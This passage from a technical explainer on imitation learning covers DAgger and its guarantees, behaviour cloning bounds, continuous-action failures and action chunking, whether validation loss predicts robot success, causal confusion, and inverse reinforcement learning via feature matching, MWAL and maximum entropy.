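3. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

After N rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation. Keeping the old data keeps the learner from forgetting ordinary driving while it learns to recover from its mistakes.

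Ross and colleagues let the expert take each action in early rollouts with a probability β that shrinks from round to round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never visit. They often got the best results by setting β to zero after the first round, so that the learner chose every action from then on.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a policy and only then finds out how that round will score it. In round i, the score is the disagreement with the expert on the states that policy π_i visits:

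ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_(π_i).

The learner's *regret*, γ_N, is its average loss over the N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if γ_N approaches zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far chooses the policy that would have done best over all past rounds. This is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola.

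Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy. When the learner does all the driving, the average loss of π_1, …, π_N on their own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one of them must do as well as the average, and the performance difference lemma then gives, for that policy,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

With strongly convex losses, γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about uT rounds are therefore enough to keep the regret's contribution to the total cost below a constant.

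The theorem assumes that every round collects unlimited data, so its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. With a few drives per round, the analysis by Ross and colleagues requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For the road with u = 2, that is 40,000 rounds before any constants, so the theorem is little help in planning how much to drive.

The other uncertainty is ε_N, which may be large if no policy in the class handles both the road and the verge well. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the growing data set becomes too hard to fit or one of the policies does well over the whole task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also stresses that the improved bounds depend on the loss the learner can achieve in the states it visits. The formal result doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex, but Bagnell reports that the approach often works well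 anyway.

### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and every method trained the same kind of linear controller, which turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

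By Bagnell's account, the cloned controller fell off the track three or four times a lap, and more demonstrations did not help because good laps are so similar. A controller trained with SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. One trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

Bagnell rules out overfitting and the limits of a linear controller as explanations for the clone's failures, which leaves distribution shift. The clone's error on held-out images was close to its training error, and DAgger's success shows that a linear controller was good enough for the track. The game also suits DAgger because it puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which limits the harm a mistake does.

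In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of every move. The learner received only a description of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages with an average length of 4,200 to 4,300 units.

The clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings included no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's rollouts included those situations, and its learner reached an average distance of 2,980. Letting the planner take some actions in early rounds raised this to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that with the learner in full control, the early data contained too many near-identical pictures of Mario stuck in one place.

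The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter and used its last guess to help predict the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and an earlier guess affected only a small part of the input, so errors had little opportunity to compound.

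### The cost stays hidden

DAgger corrects which states the learner trains on, but it still minimises a surrogate loss and leaves the cost unknown. If policies A and B from the comparison of open-road and junction errors kept their disagreement rates on the states they visit themselves, DAgger would still select B, which makes fewer mistakes but all of them at junctions. The constant u only limits how much damage this choice can do.

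Swamy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated drone that flies through a forest. The expert swerves left or right around trees, and a learner that tries to match the average of these actions flies straight into a tree. DAgger adds labels from the learner's own flights, but this doesn't help because the average of left and right is still straight ahead. When they replaced the loss with one that rewarded swerving in either direction, the drone got through the forest.

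### The price of an interactive expert

DAgger needs an expert to label every state the learner visits. A course lecture by Cevher (2025) notes that interactive learning helps with cascading errors but needs expensive queries. Robotics researchers have looked for ways to query the expert less often. With ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, the robot asks for help only in unfamiliar or risky states. A state counts as unfamiliar if several separately trained policies disagree there, and as risky if the estimated chance of completing the task is low. If either estimate is poor, the robot asks at the wrong times. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the robot instead finishes its run and then submits a batch of states that lie far from the existing data, so the expert doesn't have to watch or take over in real time.

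Whether interacting with the expert is worthwhile depends on how one measures the amount of expert data. Viano and colleagues note that a 2024 reanalysis of cloning by Foster and colleagues removes the apparent advantage of interaction when the learner can represent the expert's policy. That reanalysis measures expert data in whole demonstrated trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, queries the expert on only one state from each rollout and updates the policy immediately.

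For a deterministic expert in the policy class, Li and Zhang's guarantee for STAGGER is better than the one for cloning if an interactive label costs much less than R/u times the price of a recorded pair, where R is the largest possible total reward or cost. On the road with u = 2, R/u is 50, so a label could cost ten times as much as a recorded pair and still be worth buying. With the ditch, R/u is 1, so the advantage disappears. In simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several using half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks.

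In some tasks, expert labels can be generated automatically. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system that gathers evidence in several steps, each depending on the passages already found. The training data list the correct evidence, so a program can label any state, including one reached by retrieving a wrong passage.

A language model that learns from a larger one has a similar advantage, because the larger model can provide feedback on any text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth, L²ε, for the accumulated error of a student model that trains on a teacher's text of L tokens and then has to continue its own. *CoRD* (2026) reports that developers now train production models on the student's own samples. It also reports that students started out 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher on the teacher's text than on their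 own, and that training on their own samples left most of that difference in place. DAgger has less of this problem because its data still include the expert's own drives.

### When the expert can't recover either

If u is of order T, the gap may grow quadratically with T even with an interactive expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, an error rate of κ in any state leads to a gap of order κT². Matching rewards through rollouts does not avoid this either. Once the car is in the ditch, the expert has nothing useful to demonstrate. Its labels can still help just before that, if the learner gets into awkward positions near the edge that the recordings don't cover.

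After that, the only remedy is to make fewer mistakes. On the 100-step road, a learner that errs once in 1,000 steps has an average total cost of about 4.9 if every error ends in the ditch. If the car always recovered after one step, the cost would be 0.1. To get that low without recovering, the learner would have to err only about once in 50,000 steps.

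## Which loss to minimise, and what a low loss shows

The bound T²ε depends on how often the learner disagrees with the expert per step, but not on how its mistakes are spread across drives. On the 100-step road, a disagreement rate of 0.001 could mean one mistake in every 10 drives, or 100 mistakes in one drive out of every 1,000. In the first case, the learner can ruin 100 times as many drives. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning using the share of drives that contain any mistake. They found that cloning with the log loss often needs far fewer demonstrations of long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests.

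### Counting drives instead of steps

The log loss summed over a drive is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner would make all of the expert's choices. Chance events on the road also affect how likely a drive is, but they have the same probabilities under every policy, so they don't change which policy is best. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded drives most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

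Statisticians can bound how close the result comes to the expert in *Hellinger distance*. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the full list of states and actions in one drive, and let P(τ) and Q(τ) be its probabilities under two policies. The squared distance is

D_H²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

It is 0 if both policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, and 2 if they have no trajectory in common.

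For a deterministic expert, the square of this distance lies between p and 2p, where p is the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a drive. If q is the probability that the learner would match every action in a given expert drive, then p = 1 − E[q] and the squared distance is 2 − 2E[√q]. The bounds follow because √q lies between q and (1 + q)/2. A drive in which the learner departs from the expert fifty times counts no more than a drive with one departure.

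As in the proof of the quadratic bound, only a drive with a departure can cost more than the expert's, so the imitation gap is at most R · p, where R is the largest possible total cost of a drive. The chance p is also the same on the expert's drives as on the learner's, which share every state until the first disagreement. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it. Foster and colleagues use these facts to prove that

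J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 4R · D_H².

If the policy class has |Π| members, one of which is the expert's policy, then log-loss cloning on n demonstrated drives satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

When every step can cost up to 1, R equals T, so the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows in proportion to T. When the total cost can't exceed 1, as when the only cost is incurred once for failing to arrive, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the drive. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a later study of experts who give noisy feedback, relies on the same maximum-likelihood result.

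### What happens to the quadratic bound

Ruling out policies that disagree with the recordings shows why drive length matters less than it seemed to. Suppose a class contains 1,000 deterministic policies, including the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert in at least a tenth of all drives has at most a 0.9^n chance of matching n recorded drives perfectly. With 94 recordings, the chance that at least one such policy matches them all is at most 1,000 × 0.9^94, or about 5%. So, with 95% confidence, any policy the learner picks from those that match every recording will depart from the expert in fewer than a tenth of drives. On the 100-step road this keeps the gap below 10. If the road were twice as long, 94 recordings would still keep departures below a tenth of drives, though each departure could add twice as much cost.

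The older analysis first bounded the error rate per step, ε, by a quantity of order ln|Π|/n, then multiplied it by T². Each step of this analysis is as tight as possible for some problem, but the two worst cases conflict for a single policy that acts at every time step. A policy can have a high error rate without being ruled out by the recordings if it makes all its mistakes in a few rare drives, whereas the factor T² applies in full only if the mistakes are spread thinly over many drives. The inequality J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε remains correct, but it does not imply that cloning must need a number of demonstrations that grows with T².

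The elimination argument works with the zero-one loss alone. Foster and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this loss when the class contains only deterministic policies and the learner fits the recordings exactly. If training leaves an error of ε_opt, the gap can be of order RT · ε_opt under the zero-one loss, compared with R · ε_opt under the log loss. Part of that difference arises because they average the zero-one error over steps but sum the log loss over the whole drive. The log loss has clearer practical advantages, since gradient descent can minimise it and it works for experts who act at random.

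### The conditions on the better rate

The improvement depends on the expert and on how the learner represents its policy. The table gives the rates for tasks where each step has a cost of at most 1, leaving out constants and logarithms of n and T.

| Expert | Learner | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One policy with shared parameters | T · log\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic | A separate policy for each step | T² · log\|Π₁\| / n, where Π₁ is the largest class for one step |
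| Random, worst case | One policy with shared parameters | T · √(log\|Π\| / n) |
| Random, but no single action changes the expert's expected total cost by more than a constant | One policy with shared parameters | √(T · log\|Π\| / n) + T · log\|Π\| / n |

If each step has its own policy, a demonstrated drive provides only one example for each of the T policies, and the rate is again quadratic in T. With an interactive expert, a version of DAgger improves this rate by replacing one factor of T with the recoverability constant u. But most modern systems use one network for the whole task. For these, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the rate T/n for every policy class, even with an interactive expert and u = 1. Their proof uses only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

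An expert who acts at random is harder to copy because the learner has to estimate probabilities. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at a fork, and one branch costs 100 more than the other. After 100 recorded drives, the learner's estimate of each branch's probability is typically off by about 0.05, which changes the learner's expected cost by about 5. Halving that error takes four times as many drives. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap again grows with T², and Foster and colleagues show that interaction with the expert can't prevent this either.

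Interaction can still help despite these results. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second step offers an easy correction. A cloned learner has to learn the rule, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction instead. The number of drives DAgger needs is small and doesn't depend on how complicated the rule is. In another construction, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is following. An algorithm designed to explore would search for that state, but cloning and DAgger don't. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

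### Walker2d, Beamrider and two harder tests

Foster and colleagues tested their predictions by varying the task length from 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the expert always earned about 1. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right, and Beamrider, an Atari game with nine possible actions. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so its policy class contained the expert's policy, but it started from new random weights.

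For a given number of demonstrations, the gap in Walker2d stayed about the same as the task got longer, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest that the Beamrider gap shrank because longer runs contain more data.

The gap did grow with task length in two other tests, clearly for a language model that had to close a string of brackets in the right order and slightly for a car that dodged obstacles on a grid. The expert network's weights also grew larger, especially in the bracket task, which suggests that longer tasks needed more complex policies. This is consistent with the theory but limits how much it helps, because log|Π| may rise with T in a real task. Squared error did about as well as the log loss in Walker2d and the car game, so these experiments are better evidence about task length than about which loss to use.

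### Why steering angles break the argument

The Hellinger guarantee requires exact matches in most drives, which a learner almost never achieves with continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie illustrate this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with a learner that estimates a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. Its error can shrink to about 1/n, yet its zero-one loss stays at 1. The chance p of a departure is then also 1, so the bound R · p equals R, which is already the maximum cost of a drive. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so cloning did well there without this guarantee.

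One response is to round actions to a grid, as in the log-loss cloning that *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses. Rounding restores exact matches but adds a small error at each step, and Simchowitz and his co-authors warn that such errors can grow exponentially over a drive.

They prove this even for systems that seem easy to control. In their examples the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody corrects the system. The expert is deterministic and changes its action smoothly with the state. From n demonstrations, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to order ε_n. Even so, for any learner that returns a "simple" policy there is a task in the family where the imitation gap is at least a constant times

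min{1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the learner's action can change with the state. A policy counts as simple if it depends only on the current state, changes smoothly with it, and adds the same kind of random noise in every state. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200, although the second term caps the damage.

A one-dimensional example from the same work gives the idea. Let x be the car's distance from its intended course, u_t the correction at step t, and

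x_{t+1} = ξ · 1.1 · x_t + u_t,

where ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows which it is and stays exactly on course, so the recordings don't reveal it. Suppose the learner uses a correction proportional to its error, u_t = k · x_t. The error then grows at each step by a factor of |1.1 + k| if ξ = +1 and |k − 1.1| if ξ = −1. Whatever k is, one of these is at least 1.1, so an error of one centimetre can grow to more than a metre in 50 steps.

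The system in this small example is unstable without correction. The full proof uses a pair of stable systems in two or more dimensions, where doing nothing would be safe. The learner still has to act, because it must match the expert's recorded actions. Any simple policy that matches them destabilises one of the two systems, and the recordings don't show which one the learner is controlling.

The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without rollouts and even offline reinforcement learning with a known cost. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

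If the system is unstable without correction, the factor in the lower bound grows to 2^T, up to a constant cap, and the bound applies to every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions. These worst-case bounds rule out a general guarantee that a small error on the expert's states leads to a small error when the policy runs, but they don't show that a typical robot behaves this way.

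### Looking less often, or nudging the wheel

More complicated policies can avoid some of these lower bounds. In the one-dimensional example, the learner can alternate between the corrections −1.1x and +1.1x. If the first has the wrong sign, an error of 1 cm becomes 2.2 cm in the other direction, but the second correction removes it. *Action chunking* is a more practical way to break the assumption that each action depends only on the current state. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before receiving another observation.

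*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work when the system is stable without correction. The learner's error shrinks while a chunk runs, because the learner isn't reacting to it. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, however long the task is. The proof also assumes that the underlying policy would be stable under the dynamics it implicitly predicts, even if those predictions are wrong.

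In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting longer sequences but executing only the first action each time had much less effect. The learner output target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards them, which made the system stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking made performance far worse.

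For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. In some runs they add random noise to the expert's commands before executing them, but record the action the expert intended. In driving, this would be like nudging the steering wheel and recording how the driver corrects the car. If the system is smooth and the expert keeps it stable, training on an equal mix of noisy and ordinary runs limits the squared trajectory error to a multiple of T times the training error.

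The ordinary runs are necessary because the noise shifts the car off its normal route. In HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger without collecting data from the learner's own runs, but it performed very badly when the noisy commands were recorded as labels. The method also requires random disturbances to be safe, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that it suits very dexterous robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that plain cloning can avoid exponential growth in error without added noise if the expert's ordinary runs already vary enough.

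### Does a lower held-out loss mean a better robot?

Engineers often choose between policies by their *held-out loss*, or validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. In continuous control, this loss can be misleading. When Simchowitz and his co-authors trained a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning on their difficult system, its held-out loss fell throughout training while its cost in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own.

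Foster and colleagues got a more encouraging result in Walker2d. During one training run with the log loss, policies with a lower held-out loss earned more reward. The relationship was weaker with squared error, and some policies with nearly the same loss earned quite different rewards. Both experiments used a single simulated task.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested the question on a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four families of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations each, then compared 82 saved policies' scores on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 runs on the arm. The families were:

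- ACT, which predicts a chunk of actions directly.
- Diffusion Policy, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a chunk of actions.
- SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and also produce actions by removing noise. The π in π0.5 is only part of its name.

Their training losses measure different things, so Cowling compared them by *action error*, the average difference between predicted and demonstrated joint positions. Cowling also trained Diffusion Policy on a second version of the data, without the pause before the demonstrator's first movement. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean a lower error always went with more successes.

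| Policy | Actions executed before predicting again | Correlation of action error with success | Correlation among policies with equal data | Runs in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | −0.88 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | 50 | −0.55 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | −0.68 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses cut | 24 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses kept | 24 | −0.23 | −0.16 | 96% |

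Within each family, policies with lower action error succeeded more often, but this was because both measures improved with more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations alone predicted success about as well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would succeed more often. Most policies had only ten runs on the arm, though, so chance could have hidden a modest relationship.

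Across families, policies trained on 200 demonstrations tended to succeed more often when their action error was higher, with a rank correlation of +0.90. Diffusion Policy with the pauses kept had the lowest action error of all and succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The correlation covers only five policies, and it is partly an artefact, because errors increase with distance into the future and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24.

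The fairest comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, which Cowling scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. In runs where the arm moved, the success rates were 71% for SmolVLA and 73% for π0.5.

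### Failures that demonstrations cannot contain

Held-out demonstrations can't be used to detect a policy's failure to start moving, because the demonstrator always started. Testing on them may even favour a policy that never moves, since it scores well on frames from the pause at the beginning of a recording, when the correct action is to stay still. Cutting the pauses out of the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while its held-out scores got slightly worse. Those scores aren't strictly comparable because the held-out frames also changed, but nothing in them predicted the improvement.

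Lighting, as well as pauses, affected whether the arm started. Cowling ran the arm in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, and some Diffusion Policy models that had started in 2 of 50 runs started in 16 of 50 when the light was brighter. Held-out recordings made in the original light couldn't have shown this sensitivity. Action error was more useful once the arm was moving, and for SmolVLA its correlation with success was −0.81 among the runs that started.

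A policy's own training loss can mislead in another way. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss measures how well the network removes noise added to a demonstration, not how good its final actions are. During training, the held-out loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while with 200 demonstrations the action error fell by as much as 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

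These results come from one arm and one task in one laboratory, but earlier studies that Cowling cites found similar things. The 2021 robomimic study found that the policy with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one from the same training. In a 2024 experiment with the LeRobot software, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its held-out loss hardly changed, and Diffusion Policy improved while its loss went up. A 2026 study found that action error matched success better when measured only in the critical parts of a task, which fits the evidence that errors in free space matter less than errors near a grasp. Cowling still finds action error useful for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs, but recommends testing on the robot to choose between policies.

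### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can also score well on held-out data because it relies on a clue that works only while the expert is in control. Suppose a driver on the 100-step road brakes once, for 20 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at 98 of the 100 steps and wrong only where the braking starts and ends. When this policy drives, it starts with the brake off, so it never brakes.

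De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem *causal confusion* in 2019. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the standard example, in which a learner sees the dashboard as well as the road. The brake light comes on because the driver is braking, and the driver usually goes on braking at the next step. The learner therefore picks up the rule "brake if the light is on" instead of watching for obstacles. Extra information can thus make a cloned policy worse. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), de Haan and his co-authors proposed using targeted interventions to find out which inputs matter.

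The misleading clue can also come from the scene rather than the learner's own actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach for a cup with a bowl nearby. If the bowl is always ten centimetres to the right of the cup, then "reach for the cup" and "reach ten centimetres to the left of the bowl" produce the same actions. Held-out demonstrations with the same arrangement can't show which rule the robot learned, but a test with the bowl moved can.

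Researchers have since found several versions of the problem, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) collects many of them. Driving policies that see their own speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, which is known as the inertia problem. Cowling thinks something similar kept the robot arm at rest. The results of cutting the pauses support that explanation, but the effect of the lighting shows that it is incomplete. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Changing the wording of an instruction often has little effect on the robot's actions.

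Not everyone accepts causal confusion as a separate problem. One earlier paper attributed these failures to distribution shift, because the learner's actions affect what it sees next. That explanation fits the brake light example, where the clue stops working once the learner is driving. It fits the cup and bowl example less well, because the robot fails there when someone moves the bowl, regardless of its own actions. An interactive expert helps in the driving case under either explanation. If the learner stays at a green light because it is already stationary, the expert labels the correct action as "go", and the new data contradict the rule that a stopped car stays stopped.

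Other remedies are meant to remove the misleading inputs. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents Causal-ACT, a version of ACT that learns which parts of its observations to use. It outperformed both ordinary ACT and training on randomly varied scenes. With every input switched on, its success rate was 2%, perhaps partly because it had little training in that condition. Its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so there are too many combinations of inputs to test them all.

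Most such remedies address one version of the problem, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that none has been shown to work on another version. More recordings of the same kind may not help either. In the paper's example, a network can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs, however much data it is trained on.

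## Recovering a cost function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning evaluates a policy by the driving it produces, so it can detect failures that tests on held-out demonstrations miss, such as a policy's reliance on the brake light.

### The common loop

Most versions start with the recorded drives, a reward class and an arbitrary first policy. They then repeat four steps:

1. Propose a reward from the class that rates the expert's drives above the learner's.
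2. Find a policy that does well on that reward, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
3. Measure how the new policy behaves, such as how much of the time it keeps to the middle of the lane.
4. Compare this with the same measurements of the expert. Stop if no reward in the class separates the two by more than a chosen amount. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Only steps 1 and 4 use the demonstrations, often just as a few averages. Steps 2 and 3 depend on where actions lead, so they need rollouts or a reliable model of the road, but not the expert.

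### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of the situation. Suppose that on the 100-step road the first feature is 1 when the car is near the middle of its lane, the second is 1 when it brakes hard, and both are otherwise 0. The reward for a step is

r(s, a) = w₁ · φ₁(s, a) + w₂ · φ₂(s, a).

The learner doesn't know the weights, only that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The reward therefore lies between −1 and 1 here. Because it is linear, a policy's average reward depends only on its average features, μ(π), and the imitation gap is

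J(π) − J(π*) = T · w · (μ(π*) − μ(π)).

Suppose the expert's averages are (0.90, 0.05) and the learner's are (0.80, 0.06). The gap per step is then 0.10 · w₁ − 0.01 · w₂. It is largest when all the weight is on lane-keeping, at 0.10 per step or 10 over the whole drive. The gap over the drive would be 5.5 if the true weights were (0.5, −0.5), and 1 if only hard braking mattered.

In the next round, the loop selects the weights (1, 0) because they best separate the expert from the learner. Suppose the best policy for this reward stays near the middle of the lane 94% of the time but brakes hard on 10% of steps. It keeps to the lane better than the expert but brakes hard more often. The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are about (0.22, −0.78), and with these weights the expert earns 0.03 more reward per step than either policy.

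The learner can already do better by combining the two policies. If it tosses a coin before each drive to choose between them, its averages are (0.87, 0.08). Each is within 0.03 of the expert's, so the gap over 100 steps is at most 3 for any weights in the class.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works this way, except that it limits the sum of the squared weights and gives later steps less importance. Its worst gap is then proportional to the straight-line distance between the two sets of averages. They prove that the number of rounds before the loop ends grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The number of demonstrations needed grows at a similar rate and doesn't depend on the number of states.

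Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulation of driving on a busy highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style and chose a policy by watching the results. In the polite style, the demonstrator and the learner both spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. The learned weight on collisions was negative for that style and positive for one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so Abbeel and Ng could compare behaviour but could not measure the imitation gap.

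### Another stand-in for the unknown cost

In the two-feature example, the loop produced the weights (1, 0) and then (0.22, −0.78). Neither needs to be close to the true weights, which could be (0.5, −0.5) or any others in the class, because the bound of 3 holds for all of these. A learner that matches the expert on every reward in a class therefore closes the imitation gap without identifying the true reward. Many rewards may explain the same demonstrations equally well.

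Inverse reinforcement learning thus minimises a surrogate too. If J_r is the total cost when C = −r, the learner tries to make

max over r in the class of [J_r(π) − J_r(π*)]

as small as possible. Like the zero-one loss, this is a worst case over costs that might be the true one. But the zero-one loss covers the cost of a single step on the expert's states, whereas this surrogate covers whole drives, including wherever the learner's mistakes take it.

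The guarantee holds only for rewards in the class. If passengers mind sudden swerves, and neither feature records them, a learner could match both averages while swerving at every junction. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is always within some small distance of a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to that distance.

A larger class of cost functions protects against more possible costs but makes the expert harder to match. If the class contains every cost function with values between 0 and 1, the surrogate is zero only when the learner takes the same actions in the same states as often as the expert does. Ten recorded drives are enough to estimate two averages roughly, but not the frequency of every combination of camera image and steering angle.

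### Doing better than the expert

Feature matching reproduces the expert's faults along with the expert's skill. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. They recast the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights:

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ(π*)).

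The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer replaces a bad feature such as "hard braking" with a good one, "no hard braking". The learner may choose at random between policies, as before. The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy scores at least as well as the expert. It is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

The MWAL algorithm starts by weighting all features equally. In each round it finds a good policy for the current weights, measures that policy's features, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does worst relative to the expert. With k features, the bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k. For 1,000 features, ln k is about 7 and k ln k is about 7,000, although the constants differ.

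In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove fast without caring about collisions and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both the speed and the collision rate. MWAL drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, but MWAL did not hit cars or leave the road. MWAL did better because it used the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, which the demonstrations contradicted. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative, but if every feature has its negative, v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to matching the demonstrator.

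Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown dynamics. It uses recordings of the expert to estimate where actions lead, and assumes that any action the expert rarely took leads to a dead end. This avoids rollouts, but it needs enough recordings to estimate the dynamics in the states the expert often visits.

### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can have the same average features, and feature matching alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over routes that still matches the expert's averages. Randomness here means *entropy*, which is highest when probability is spread evenly. When each turn always leads to the same street, the resulting distribution is

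P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

where f(τ) is the total of each feature along route τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and a route with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely.

The maximum-entropy model compares whole routes, not just the next turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share the same first turn. This model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that scores each turn only by the best route beyond it gives one half to the route with its own first turn and a quarter to each of the other two.

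To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in proportion to

(expert's average feature totals) − (model's average feature totals).

If the expert's routes include more highway miles than the model's, the weight on highway miles rises and the model uses highways more. The adjustment stops when the totals match. At that point, the weights also make the recorded routes as probable as this model allows.

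Computing the model's averages by listing every route would take far too long. Ziebart and colleagues instead make a backward pass from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the routes that each turn leads to. This gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each street. This version requires a map or some other model, because both passes depend on which street each turn leads to.

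They applied it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features described properties such as road type, speed and turns. They used one set of weights for trips to all destinations. The predicted routes matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

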